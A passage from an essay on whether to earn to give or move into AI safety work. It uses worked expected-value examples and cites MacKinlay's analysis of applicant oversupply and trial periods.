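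Suppose Ruth is earning in the scarce field and sees an even chance that funding will be abundant in five years. Direct work would then add $140,000 a year more than donating. If she keeps up with the research, her chance of being able to switch rises from 20 to 60 per cent, but she takes a less demanding job and donates $10,000 a year less. Over the ten years after a switch, she gains an expected

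0.5 × 0.4 × $140,000 × 10 = $280,000

She gives up $50,000 in donations over the first five years. The field is short of money then, so those donations would have done as much good as about $160,000 later. Keeping up is still worthwhile, though by less than it first appears, and it would not be worthwhile if the chance of abundance were below about 28 per cent.

### Trying for a direct job before settling on earning

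Gareth can apply for research jobs while keeping his current one. If he got an offer, he could contribute $60,000 a year more through research than he does by donating. If he would stay for five years, a 10 per cent chance of an offer is worth $30,000. Even if the applications take a hundred hours of his evenings, that is an expected $300 per hour, more than most engineers could earn and donate from overtime.

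Leaving his job to search is much riskier. He would lose $50,000 in donations over six months, and to make up for this, full-time preparation would have to raise his chance of an offer from 10 to 27 per cent. If he also lived on $30,000 of savings that he could have donated, that chance would have to reach 37 per cent.

In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, MacKinlay models a similar engineer in more detail. She is in her mid-thirties, donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to live on for six months. If she values direct work highly, it can be rational for her to attempt a move that will probably fail. But if she stops donating during the attempt, MacKinlay thinks other people very likely lose more than they gain. The engineer could instead donate those savings.

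His answer depends on how widely talent varies. If the best candidates are only somewhat better than the rest, a successful applicant displaces someone nearly as good, however many people apply. If a few people would contribute vastly more than everyone else, being hired from a large pool is evidence of being one of them, so the expected gain from being hired rises with the number of applicants. Nobody has measured how widely talent varies in AI safety.

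Even if a few applicants are exceptional, too many people may try. In one of MacKinlay's examples, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals still have reason to apply until there are more than 178,000. One more attempt costs the applicant about $690, whereas the field would benefit if people stopped applying once another applicant added less than $18,000 a year. The numbers come from illustrative assumptions, but the problem arises whenever a failed attempt costs the field much more than trying costs the applicant. Organisations that encourage people to apply have little reason to correct the problem, because they don't bear the costs of failure either.

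MacKinlay recommends small tests of a career change, such as applying for a few jobs before resigning or asking a funder for a transition grant. If the funder refuses, he advises people to stay in their current jobs. Training programmes offer another test. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations suggested ways to prepare for jobs in the field, most often BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Gareth can learn from an introductory course whether he likes the subject, though completing it is weak evidence that he would be good at research.

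A trial can be worthwhile even when direct work is the worse choice on average. Suppose a recent graduate could donate $60,000 a year. She has a 10 per cent chance of being an outstanding researcher who adds $300,000 a year and a 90 per cent chance of being an ordinary one who adds $20,000. Her expected contribution from research is $48,000 a year, so if she had to choose one route for ten years, she should donate. But if a research group offers her a one-year post that shows which kind of researcher she is, she can stay if she is outstanding and otherwise leave to earn. The ten years are then worth

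$48,000 + 9 × (0.1 × $300,000 + 0.9 × $60,000) = $804,000

compared with $600,000 from donating throughout. Even if the year away from industry permanently reduced her donations to $40,000, the total would be $642,000. The trial gains most early in a career, when she has more years left in which to use what she learns and less salary to lose. It would gain little if AI were likely to make her research obsolete within two or three years.

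She would learn much less about her ability from a rejected application than from a year in the job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with later performance. A few rejections should therefore lower her estimate of her own ability only slightly, though twenty in a row would be a good reason to keep earning to give.
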